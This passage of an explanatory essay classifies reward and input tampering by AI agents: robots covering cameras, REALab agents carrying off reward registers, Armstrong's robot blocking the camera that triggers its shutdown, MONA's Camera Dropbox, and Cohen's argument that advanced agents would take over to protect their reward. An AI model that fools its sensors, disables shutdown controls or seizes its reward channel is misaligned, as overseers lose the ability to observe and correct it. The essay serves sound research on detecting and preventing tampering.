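The simplest case is a cleaning robot that turns its head from a desk to the floor. A cup on the desk leaves its view, so removing the cup would no longer affect the image. This changes the relationship between the cup and the image, but it isn't tampering, because designers who give a robot a movable head expect it to look in different directions.

Shutting its eyes also blinds the robot to the cup, but this case is different. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and closes its eyes instead of cleaning. While its eyes are shut, no mess in the office can affect its reward. Designers might let the robot close its eyes briefly, for example to keep cleaning spray off the lenses, but they would not intend it to collect reward for a clean office during that time. A robot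 that faced a blank wall all day would be in much the same position, so the intended range has to cover which movements are permitted, how long each can last, and whether the robot can earn reward during it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists an agent closing its eyes under "partially observed goals", where designers can reward only an imperfect measure of the task. It lists a board-game agent tampering with the sensor that counts its score under "environmental embedding", because every reward must be computed by something physical that an agent might reach. In Everitt and Hutter's model, both could be input tampering. Altering the score sensor is input tampering if the sensor sends its reading to a separate reward function, but it is reward-function tampering if the sensor itself computes the reward.

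The cleaning robot could also leave its camera alone and sweep the litter behind a cabinet, where the camera can't see it. The camera would still show any new litter dropped in the middle of the floor. If S_t records the position of each piece of litter, Θ^O_t hasn't changed, since litter behind the cabinet was never visible. The robot has gamed a reward that covers only part of the room. Describing the state more coarsely, as "clean" or "not clean", would imply that the image has stopped tracking it, but this would count a poorly placed camera as tampering by the robot.

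The robot claw that blocked a human rater's view is closer to the photograph. If the object had been a few centimetres further from the claw, the rater would have seen little or no difference, and the claw would have hidden a red ball just as well. A claw sometimes has to pass in front of the object to pick it up, so a brief obstruction is within the intended range, but staying there while the rater judges the clip is not. In a post on specification gaming, DeepMind (2020) uses the case as an example of how inaccurate human feedback can mislead a learned reward. This is consistent with calling it input tampering, since Everitt and Hutter consider input tampering a type of gaming.

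The self-driving car with the GPS bug is the hardest case to classify, because the answer depends on how the bug works. Suppose the receiver reports that the car has arrived whenever it is under a certain bridge. Parking there changes the car's position, which belongs to S_t, and the receiver processes that position as it always has. The designers never intended the receiver to work this way, but the car didn't cause it to, so by the definition there is no tampering. Now suppose the car sends the receiver a malformed message that makes it report the destination from then on, which changes Θ^O_t. Everitt and Hutter list the bug as an example of input tampering but don't specify which kind of bug it is. An investigator could park a second car with the same model of receiver in the same spot. If that receiver also reports arrival, the first car probably found the fault rather than created it.

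### Who decides what range is intended

In nearly all these cases, the verdict depends on the intended range, which somebody has to decide. For reward functions, Everitt and Hutter specify it fairly concretely with a set of permitted combinations of state and action, which they call the intended-RF (reward function) conditions. In the companion example, the agent must not walk around the user, who would correct its reward function, and must not visit the tiles that control the reward. A program could check both conditions at every step.

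They give no general procedure for sensors. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, they say that any fake takes the observation function outside its intended range. Designers could write comparable conditions for a real camera, for example that nothing stays within a metre of the lens for more than ten seconds, that the lights stay on, and that the cable to the computer carries only live video.

This brings the designers' intentions back into the mechanism test, but they now have to state how the camera should operate, which is a narrower question than what the reward is for. They have often answered it already in an installation manual or a calibration record. Two designers who disagree about whether the system earns its reward for diamonds or for images may well agree that the lens should be uncovered. A company that wrote its rewards as rules about images to avoid having tampering to report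 would also find it hard to argue that it intended its security camera to operate with a photograph over the lens. A film crew that wants the photograph there could include it in the conditions.

The advantage disappears if the designers define the intended range as "any view that doesn't mislead us about the diamond". They would then have to know where the diamond is before they could judge the camera, and the mechanism test would add little to the outcome test. Defining the range by physical conditions avoids this problem, but the conditions will always be incomplete. For example, a rule against objects near the lens wouldn't exclude a bright light that dazzles the camera from across the room.

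### When the agent can pick up its own reward

Kumar and colleagues built REALab to study these problems in a simulation where the sensor and the reward are physical objects. REALab stores rewards only in registers, which are objects in a 3D world that the agent can push, carry or throw. In an ordinary simulator, by contrast, the agent receives the reward as a number that nothing in the simulated world can alter.

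The main type of register consists of two blocks, a base and an offset, and its value is the distance between them along one axis. If the base is at position 0, the simulator stores a reward of 1 by putting the offset block at position 1. If the agent then pushes the offset block to position 30, the reward reads as 30, but only until the simulator stores the next reward and puts the offset block back where it belongs. If the agent instead moves the base block to −30, a stored 1 reads as 31. Every later reward is also too high by 30, because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's original position.

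In the simulation, a meter measures something exactly, such as the number of apples the agent has collected, and stores the result in a register. A feedback provider, which stands in for a human supervisor or a reward program, reads that register and writes a reward to a second one. The agent can tamper with either register, but the researchers can find which link was changed by comparing the value that went into each register with the value that came out. An engineer at the vault can't make this comparison because there is no record of what the camera should have shown.

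In one task from *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. An agent trained by standard reinforcement learning ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off. The paper counts an episode as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. The standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Its average true reward was only 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent that received its true reward directly during training.

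These figures depend partly on the set-up. The standard agent's tampering rate varied by 20% across three training runs. In several experiments, Kumar and colleagues also had to adjust the distance between the registers and the apples, because an agent that rarely came near the registers didn't learn that it could tamper. They list this as a limitation because they expect opportunities for tampering to arise more naturally from the task in real applications.

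They also describe two agents that learned from other kinds of feedback. One copied a demonstrator's actions, gathering apples and leaving the registers alone. The other learned from a score for each possible action and tried to maximise that score one step at a time. It gathered apples until it came close to a register, then picked the register up. All the agents could move the registers, so knowing that a link is exposed isn't enough to predict whether an agent will interfere with it.

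REALab separates gaming from tampering at the feedback provider. Kumar and colleagues call it reward gaming when the provider's feedback doesn't represent what the designers want, and tampering when the provider supplies the right feedback but the agent receives something else. This distinction works well when the blocks that hold the meter readings move after the provider has set them, but less well for a photograph over a lens, which misleads the provider before it gives any feedback. REALab's mathematical model has the same gap, because it applies corruption only to the provider's output and assumes that the provider's inputs arrive intact. The simulation is more realistic, because the agent can move the blocks and the provider shares the agent's view, which may misrepresent the world depending on where the agent looks.

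Kumar and colleagues doubt that the boundary is ever quite sharp. In one of their examples, a personal assistant learns from a survey its user fills in. If the assistant increases the magnification of the user's screen, it mostly changes the user's surroundings, but it also affects the feedback if parts of the survey become harder to notice. They also argue that tampering with a function is no different from corrupting its output at every step, provided the agent observes the same feedback. That is true for the training algorithm, but the difference still matters to an engineer, because restoring the reward program won't fix a covered lens.

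They also say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback depends on. Even the agent that received its true reward directly crossed the tampering threshold in 6% of episodes, although it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Kumar and colleagues mention random exploration and the simulation's physics as possible causes of such corruption, and recommend comparing an agent's corruption and task performance with a baseline agent's. With a baseline of 6%, accidental corruption is a poor explanation for the standard agent's 78%.

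## Ask whether the change served the agent's reward

An engineer who finds a photograph over the lens knows that the image no longer depends on the diamond, but she doesn't yet know why the photograph is there. To apply the incentive test, she must find out whether the system could have earned more reward by covering the lens, whether it did, and whether it covered the lens for that reason.

The agent's purpose in making a change can differ from the change's effect on its reward. Suppose the arm knocks a shelf while locking up on the night of a theft, and a jeweller's poster slides down in front of the camera. The system gains a reward of 1 that it did nothing to seek. On another night it deliberately hangs its photograph in front of the camera, but upside down, so the program doesn't recognise the diamond and the system gets no reward. If it hangs the photograph correctly on a night when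 the diamond stays where it is, it gets a reward of 1, just as it would have with a clear lens.

### What the photograph is worth

Suppose again that a thief comes every night and that honest guarding keeps the diamond 90% of the time. The tape holding the photograph now gives way one night in a hundred, so the photograph satisfies the program 99% of the time.

| What the system does | Average observed reward | Average intended reward |
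|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Guards | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hangs the photograph and doesn't guard | 0.99 | 0 |
| Guards and hangs the photograph | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The last observed reward is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9, because on the one night in a hundred when the tape fails, there is still a 90% chance that the system kept the diamond.

Replacing honest guarding with the photograph raises the system's reward by 0.09 a night, or 2.7 over a month of 30 nights. Continuing to guard once the photograph is up adds only another 0.009 a night, so if the company deducted 0.01 a night from the system's reward for the electricity guarding uses, the system would do best to stop guarding.

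The incentive to use the photograph depends on how well guarding works. If guarding kept the diamond 99.5% of the time, the photograph alone would earn less than guarding, although adding it would still be worth a little as insurance. Inspections also weaken the incentive. Suppose somebody opens the vault on random nights and sets the reward to 0 if a photograph covers the lens. With an inspection one night in eleven, on average, the photograph alone earns 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9, the same as guarding without it.

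### The path from the arm to the reward

Everitt and Hutter use a causal influence diagram to look for incentives before they have any numbers. In this graph, squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The event must therefore lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward.

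The photograph lies on this path:

A₁ → Θ^O₂ → O₂ → R₂

The arm hangs the photograph (A₁), which changes how the image depends on the diamond (Θ^O₂). This changes the morning image (O₂), which changes the reward (R₂). Honest guarding leads to the same reward through the state of the vault (S₂) instead of through Θ^O₂.

If any arrow on the path is missing, and no other path leads from the sensor to the reward, the agent can't gain by tampering. For example, the robot that drapes a dust sheet over the vault's camera can't gain by blocking the camera if its reward depends only on the floor. A complete path shows only that the agent may gain by tampering. The diagram is the same whether guarding works 90% or 99.5% of the time. It would also be the same if the program gave a reward of 1 for every image, and then the photograph wouldn't increase the agent's reward. Everitt and Hutter therefore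 claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. They say a diagram can rule out such a goal but can never prove that the agent has one.

If a diagram shows no path from a sensor to the agent's reward, the diagram may be incomplete. In a gridworld from *MONA* (2025), the agent earns reward for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the first one. The reward function doesn't use the camera's image, but blocking the camera still increases the agent's total reward because the agent can then push in more boxes. An engineer who drew only the path through the reward program would miss this. She needs to list everything that depends on the sensor, including alarms, timers and the people who watch the feed.

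### One camera or two

The photograph may reduce the system's later reward if the system also depends on the camera to see. The diagram then has another path, from the observation to the agent's next action and on to a later reward, and an agent that corrupts its own observations may lose reward through that path.

Suppose the system earns an extra 0.2 a night for opening the door to the night watchman, whom it recognises through the vault's only camera. Covering the lens gains 0.09 but loses 0.2, so a system that has to choose between guarding with a clear lens and relying on the photograph should leave the lens clear. If the company then gives the system a second camera of its own, the system can cover the first, still recognise the watchman, and gain the full 0.09. Everitt and Hutter point out that, in general, separate observations remove this disincentive and so strengthen the net incentive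 to tamper.

A shared camera is only partial protection, because the agent might not need to see the whole time. The vault's program reads one image each morning, so the system could keep the lens clear all night, let the watchman in, and hang the photograph a minute before the reading. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent that has filled its whole view with fake diamonds can't see the board, but by then it only has to walk to the goal area and stay there.

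### The delusion box

The photograph is a crude version of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which lets an agent choose what it observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives the definition as a function d from observations to observations:

o = d(o_e)

Here o_e is the observation the environment sends, and o is the one the agent receives. A photograph that always stayed up would be a d that returns an image of a diamond regardless of what is on the pedestal.

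Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the box because it can get a constant reward of 1 there, while its expected average reward outside is below 1. The argument also accounts for how likely the agent thinks it is that the box exists. A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and it chooses the box because the box can show it the goal at once. A prediction-seeking agent chooses the box because its observations are easy to predict if the box always shows the same thing. Ring and Orseau argue that only a knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently choose the box, presumably because observations it controls teach it little about the world.

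*Model-based Utility Functions* notes that Ring and Orseau's formal arguments are not complete proofs. It adds that the knowledge-seeking agent has a very specialised utility function and way of discounting the future, so the agent isn't a model for agents meant for other uses. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) proposes instead to define an agent's utility in terms of its learned model of the environment.

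The prediction-seeking agent is the important case for the incentive test because it has no reward signal and still gains from the box. An analyst therefore has to establish what a system maximises before looking for a gain. All three agents that choose the box are vulnerable because they score their observations, which the box controls.

### Two hypotheses about where reward comes from

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers what an advanced agent would conclude about its goal from the rewards it receives. Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, software reads the number in the image,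 and the agent receives that number as its reward.

Two hypotheses fit all the agent's experience. The reward equals the number on the box under what Cohen calls the distal model, and the number that reaches the camera under the proximal model. These numbers are identical as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so past data cannot show which hypothesis is correct.

The agent can refute the distal model by experiment. If it holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6, it receives a reward of 1. No experiment can refute the proximal model in the same way, because the reward does come through the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent can never separate "the message from the referent", and so has reason to intervene in the provision of its reward.

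In the vault example, the agent's two hypotheses are that its rewards follow the diamond rule or that they follow the image rule. The designers may have written the diamond rule and meant it, but the rewards they send follow the image rule, and a curious agent would discover this from a single trial with a photograph.

The argument up to this point needs four assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
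- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so runs an experiment when the information is worth the cost. Cohen has designed an agent that violates this assumption, and he thinks it could be safe for that reason.
- It doesn't consider the distal model far more plausible from the start.
- Experiments are cheap.

If the agent also has enough options to take over the world and can beat the people who try to stop it, Cohen expects it to take over and to spend all the resources it can get on protecting its reward. An incident analyst can ignore these two further assumptions, because an agent can have a reason to cover a lens without any chance of seizing power.

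Cohen himself points out where the argument fails. A chess program could in principle suppose that it is on Earth, inside a computer that someone could interfere with, but this is so much more complicated than "I get reward when I win at chess" that the program would never test it. A short-sighted agent is also unlikely to experiment. Suppose the vault system would have to give up one full night's reward to find out whether it can fool the camera. If it can, it gets 0.99 a night from then on instead of 0.9. With N nights left, including the night of the experiment, the experiment is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than 10/(N − 1). That is about 34% with 30 nights left and about 3% with 300. With ten nights or fewer, even certain success wouldn't make up for the lost night.

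One of the interviewers suggests covering the camera with paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this message also has to reach the agent through a physical signal, such as a button press. The agent can then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which its reward is the number that reaches the camera while nobody is pressing the button. He concedes that enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to look into it.

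Another objection is that a clever agent would find it easier to edit its own code than to take over the world. By Everitt and Hutter's definitions that would be reward-function tampering, so the argument would be wrong about which kind of tampering to expect. Cohen answers that people would notice the edit and switch the agent off, so the agent would also have to secure its position. This defends his forecast of a takeover, but it doesn't show that an agent would rather tamper with the camera than edit its code.

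### Does the agent want reward at all?

A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. To meet this definition, the vault system would have to prefer an empty pedestal with a photograph over it, which earns 1, to a safe diamond behind a dirty lens, which earns 0. An agent can meet the definition without explicitly representing reward. In a later note, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives, without a model of the world to plan with.

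Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To succeed, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should try to do. The agent can interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it "reward". In a forum comment, he similarly argues that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test hypotheses about which events lead to reinforcement, or else fail at certain tasks. He also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

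The two positions overlap more than one would expect from the titles. Cohen accepts that a system trained for a narrow task such as chess may just want to win, or in his terms, be convinced of the distal model. The training algorithm maximises reward in either case, but what the trained system pursues is an open question. Nobody can settle it by argument for every system, and Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised agent, not one they have trained, so it is better to test the particular system.

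### Purpose as part of the definition

Purpose matters most for the term "measurement tampering", because Roger and colleagues require both purpose and measurements that are too robust to fail together by chance.

These two conditions support each other. Suppose a camera, a scale and a night watchman each have a one in a hundred chance of accidentally reporting that the diamond is still there after a theft, and their errors are independent. All three will be wrong about the same theft only one time in a million, so when that happens, an accident is a poor explanation. A single covered camera is much weaker evidence, since accidents alone would make the camera wrong about one theft in a hundred.

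The calculation assumes the errors are independent, and it doesn't identify who is responsible. A thief who leaves a glass replica of the right weight could fool the camera, the scale and the watchman with one act. The deception would be deliberate, but the thief would be responsible for it.

### Remove the gain and watch

A test for purpose needs a definition of purpose that applies to machines. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose one in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Under their definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent.

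In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't have lit the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He knew the fire would destroy the car, but he didn't intend that, because he would have lit the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

We can do the same calculation for the vault. The photograph earns 0.99 a night and doing nothing earns 0. Now fix the morning image so that it shows a diamond on every night when the photograph would have stayed up:

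reward from the photograph = 0.99 ≤ 0.99 = reward from doing nothing, with the image fixed

Doing nothing has become just as good, so the system intended the image to show a diamond. If we instead hold fixed that the diamond is missing, doing nothing still earns 0. The system therefore didn't intend to lose the diamond, and the loss is a side effect, like Alice's car. Ward and colleagues define direct intent. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain, and under that standard the system would be responsible for losing the diamond as well.

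The definition also applies to each night separately. Suppose a system guards the diamond but also keeps the photograph up in case guarding fails. It intentionally causes the image only on the nights when guarding does fail, because on the other nights the image would have shown a diamond anyway.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its reward. Instrumental goals must meet the same condition, and in both cases the path is necessary but not sufficient. Whether an outcome is an instrumental goal depends on what the best policies would gain, while whether the agent intends it depends on why that agent chose its policy.

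They then give a version that an observer can apply without knowing the agent's goals or beliefs, by fixing the outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent finds the best policy each time an outcome is fixed this way and departs from its default behaviour only to gain strictly more reward.

At the vault, the engineer could tell the system it will receive a reward of 1 every night for a month, whatever the image shows. If it stops hanging the photograph, it had probably been hanging it for the reward. She should also subtract a small amount, say 0.01, from the reward each time the arm moves. Without this penalty, the system would have no reason to stop, even if it had been hanging the photograph only for the reward.

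Ward and colleagues apply the test to an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level. It had been collecting coins throughout its training without intending to. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when a coin was put in front of it. Strictly, the researchers should have fixed every relevant combination of outcomes, which is impractical, so the result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour.

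They also tried the test on GPT-4, which they told to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. The apple case shows that the model wasn't just reacting to the name of a fruit. These are single demonstrations, so they don't measure how often the model behaves this way.

One of their trials misleadingly suggests that GPT-4 intended to teach a user to make explosives. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed to the model what the text was, or changed the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

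The engineer faces the same problem if her system reads text. If she tells it "photographs no longer earn reward", she also reveals that somebody knows about the photographs, and it may stop for that reason. If she changes the program secretly, she avoids the hint, but the system may carry on because it has no information that the photographs have stopped earning reward. It is better to announce a flat reward without mentioning the camera. As a control, she can announce something irrelevant on other nights, such as new paint in the corridor.

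### When training selected the behaviour

The test is hardest to apply to a system that never foresaw any gain. Suppose that early in training, the arm happened to leave a photograph in front of the lens on a few nights when there was a theft. The system received a reward of 1 instead of 0, and the training algorithm made those movements more likely. Many nights later, the system hangs the photograph every evening, much as the CoinRun agent runs to the right, though nothing in the system represents the camera's role in its reward.

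Everitt and Hutter's diagrams apply to this system too, since they describe the actual causes of reward rather than the agent's understanding of them. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether an agent needs advanced causal reasoning to exploit a path to reward, and remark that competence often comes before comprehension.

If the engineer removes the gain from the finished system, it will keep covering the lens, and she will conclude that it wasn't acting for the reward. She will be right, but the reward still explains why the system behaves this way. To show this, she has to train a new system from the start, with no reward for a covered lens, and see whether the photograph appears.

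| Finished system, gain removed | New system, trained without the gain | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Never starts | It acted for the reward |
| Carries on | Never starts | Training selected the behaviour for its reward, without foresight |
| Carries on | Starts anyway | Something else, such as the way the arm parks |

Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition could also apply to the training process as a whole, since that process behaves differently when the rewards change. They acknowledge that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more a system resembles a rational agent. A training algorithm that reinforces whatever earned reward has little resemblance to a rational agent, so the definition fits it less well.

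How to classify the middle row then depends on the term. It is input tampering by Everitt and Hutter's definition, which doesn't require a purpose, because the agent caused the change and took the camera outside its intended range. It is less clear whether the same behaviour across several robust measurements would be measurement tampering, since behaviour selected by training isn't chance but isn't quite purposeful either. It seems best to reserve Roger and colleagues' term for systems that stop when they no longer gain from the behaviour, and to record the others as input tampering that training selected.

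The distinction affects what the engineer should expect next. If she bolts a cage over the lens, a system that hangs the photograph out of habit will keep trying to hang it, at least until further training rewards some other trick. A system that acts for the reward may immediately start looking for another way to put a diamond in the image.

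## Worked cases: blocked cameras and the diamond vault

A cage over the lens would keep the photograph away from it, but a system can often block a camera with objects it already handles. In two related simulations, a robot that pushes boxes uses one of them to block a camera's view. Unlike the vault camera, this camera controls when the robot stops and plays no part in scoring the boxes.

### Six blocks and an off switch

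Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) describes a robot that pushes blocks around a grid with a hole in the bottom right corner. *AI Risk Demos*, a page on gwern.net, gives the grid as 5 by 7 squares, with six blocks. Jaan Tallinn had suggested a model that people could analyse without loaded words such as "autonomy" or "consciousness", so everything in Armstrong's model follows a simple rule.

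The programmer wants the robot to push one block into the hole and stop. The robot loses a tiny amount of reward, ε, for each step it takes. It receives a reward of 1, and no more, if there is a block in the hole after it has shut down. A separate controller shuts the robot down. The controller's only input is a camera in the bottom left corner, which looks along the bottom row into the hole, and it turns the robot off as soon as a block appears there.

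The trouble comes from noise. Each block in the hole has only a 99% chance of producing the reward, so with n blocks the robot's chance of getting it is

1 − 0.01ⁿ

This is 0.99 for one block, 0.9999 for two and 0.999999999999 for six. The robot does better with more blocks, but the controller will stop it after the first. If it can predict how the controller reacts, it can get round this as follows:

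1. It pushes a block into the bottom row, between the camera and the hole.
2. It pushes the other five blocks into the hole, out of the camera's sight.
3. It goes back to the first block and pushes that in too. The camera can now see into the hole, and the controller turns the robot off.

The gain is so small that the plan depends heavily on ε. The second block raises the expected reward by 0.0099, so if each step reduced the reward by 0.001, ten extra steps would outweigh that gain. The sixth block adds less than one ten-billionth to the expected reward.

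Armstrong later programmed a simplified version and described it in *Toy model of the AI control problem: animated version*. He varied how many steps ahead the robot could plan. At a depth of 3, the robot crashes itself to avoid losing reward on further steps. At 6, it pushes one box into the hole and the controller turns it off, as intended. At 17, it blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes, and by 20 it pushes in all of them. A designer who had tested the robot at a depth of 6 would have had no warning of what happens at 17. But the result also depends on the rules. One commenter recalled trying to make a demo behave deceptively but finding that the robot's best move was to do exactly what people wanted.

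Armstrong points out that a system learning by trial and error could find the same plan without any model of the controller. He also describes a version with two programs, in which one names a block and the other pushes it. The first program names a block that has to pass in front of the camera, waits until that block is there, and then names a different one. Each command is an ordinary instruction to push a block, so an analyst who checked the commands one at a time would find nothing wrong.

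### Camera Dropbox

Camera Dropbox, the gridworld in *MONA* where blocking a camera lets the agent push in more boxes, builds on Armstrong's model. Most of the experiments use a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. The camera sits just outside the grid on the right and points along the bottom row towards the hole. The agent starts in a random position, and neither box starts at the edge of the grid. An episode lasts at most 50 steps and ends early if the camera detects a box going into the hole.

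The agent's total observed reward for an episode is

(boxes in the hole) − 0.01 × (steps taken)

The researchers also define an ideal reward, which the agent never observes. It gives +1 for the first box and −1 for each further box, so pushing in both boxes earns 0.

To get both boxes into the hole, the agent can push one down into the bottom row and leave it there, then push the other to the left edge and down into the hole. It then pushes the first box along the bottom row into the hole. By the time the camera sees this, the agent has earned both rewards. An agent that finishes within 50 steps scores at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while one that pushes in a single box in full view always scores less than 1. The gain from pushing in both boxes is therefore more than 0.5, at least fifty times as large as in Armstrong's original model, where it never reached 0.01.

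The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary training gives an action credit for the rewards that come after it, while MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. In Camera Dropbox, they calculated this score from an ideal agent that pushes in one box. An agent trained with MONA gains nothing at the moment it blocks the camera, and the later reward for the second box doesn't count towards that decision.

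In the first experiments, the researchers computed the best action for every position and varied the horizon, the number of future steps the calculation covered. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did the task as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When they added random noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, they could find one at which it did so without blocking the camera.

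They then trained neural networks in the same environment, averaging over ten runs of each method. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, worked out the final rates from the data they released:

| Training | Blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

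These figures confirm what the released data contain, but they aren't an independent replication. Heath also ran small experiments that replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn which actions to approve. In the best of these, the agent never hacked the reward, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that mostly fails at the task has had little chance to show whether it would block the camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

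### A legal move that disables a sensor

Whether a move is legal doesn't help with the classification, because a simulation permits every move an agent can make in it. Pushing a box into the bottom row is legal in Camera Dropbox in the same sense that hanging a photograph is legal for the vault's robot arm.

The outcome test is easy to apply because the researchers wrote down both rewards. If we ignore the penalty for steps, an agent that pushes in both boxes receives 2 when it should have received 0. Under Roger and colleagues' glossary, this is gaming if the reward on paper is the reward for each box, and reward tampering if the reward on paper is the ideal reward.

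To apply the mechanism test, suppose an engineer drops a box into the hole by hand. If the bottom row is empty, the camera detects the box and the episode ends. If another box is blocking the camera's view, nothing happens. By putting that box there, the agent has disabled the sensor, whether or not the rules allow the move.

This doesn't yet show that the agent tampered with its reward. *MONA* describes Camera Dropbox as a case where an agent can interfere with sensors that the reward function depends on, but the reward for each box doesn't depend on the camera. Two boxes really are in the hole, so the reward function's input is correct at each step, and there is no input tampering by Everitt and Hutter's definition.

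The description makes more sense for the episode as a whole. The designers wanted a reward for one box but wrote a rule that rewards every box, and they relied on the camera to stop the count at one. The camera therefore helps determine the agent's total reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. If the total is what matters, the camera is part of the reward channel, and blocking it is reward tampering. This seems the better reading of Camera Dropbox. It fits Armstrong's model less well, because there the reward rule itself has a limit of 1 and the camera exists to turn the robot off, so the robot is disabling a safeguard in order to game its reward.

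The mechanism test also needs an intended range, because an honest agent may push its only box to the hole along the bottom row and block the camera for a few steps on the way. This is harmless as long as no other box goes in meanwhile. A commenter on Armstrong's model suggested ending the simulation whenever anything obstructs the view, but that would also stop an agent taking this honest route. A better rule would forbid any box from entering the hole while another box blocks the camera's view. A program could check this at every step, and it would distinguish the honest route from the trick without considering the agent's intent.

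The incentive test supports the same verdict. Blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward by more than 0.5, and the researchers also tried removing that gain. They took an agent that always hacked its reward and kept training it with MONA. It stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in one box, in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed. MONA can therefore correct an agent that already blocks the camera, as well as steer a new agent away from learning to do so. But the result doesn't show that the original agent foresaw its reward, because the further training changed the agent.

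In Camera Dropbox, the mechanism test determines whether moving the box counts as obstructing the camera or as an ordinary push. If it obstructs the camera, it may also be reward tampering, depending on what the designers used the camera for.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault, the original vault in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, chooses its actions by predicting their results, not by learning from a daily reward. The building is full of sensors and actuators (motors, locks and other devices the system can operate), and the owner doesn't know how to combine them to stop a thief.

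A model called the predictor takes video from the camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the SmartVault carried out those actions. People judge whether such videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgements. A search then tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good.

This system can choose to cover the lens with a picture of the diamond without ever having tried it. An accurate predictor will output a video of a diamond for any sequence that does this, so the search will rate that sequence highly. A person could spot the trick in a short sequence, but many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow.

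The first two tests are therefore hard to apply. The outcome test requires someone to open the vault and look, but the night in question hasn't happened yet. For the mechanism test, the engineer would have to stage a plan she doesn't understand. Only the incentive test is easy to apply, because the search will choose any plan that produces a better-looking video.

### Why extra cameras only postpone the problem

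An obvious response is to install more cameras, perhaps pointed at each other. Suppose the program now pays only if every camera shows the diamond, and each camera needs its own photograph. As before, honest guarding succeeds 90% of the time and each photograph stays up 99% of the time. If the photographs fall independently, a system that relies on them with k cameras is paid with probability

0.99ᵏ

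This is 0.904 with ten cameras and 0.895 with eleven, so honest guarding becomes the better choice at eleven cameras. If the system finds better tape, which holds 99.9% of the time, the owner needs 106 cameras. If it can replace the video in the cable that all the cameras share, the number of cameras no longer matters.

*MONA* reports a version of this delay in a variant of Camera Dropbox with four translucent boxes. The experiment varied how many boxes the agent needed to block the camera. When it needed more, the agent could be trained to plan further ahead before it learned to block the camera, but an agent trained to plan far enough ahead could still learn to do it.

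*Eliciting latent knowledge* recommends independent sensors as a sensible precaution but gives two reasons not to rely on them. First, they may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, wants methods that hold up even in the worst case. Second, an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it is in an unstable position, because that system is searching for ways to fool the owner and has information about the vault that the owner lacks.

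### Two reporters

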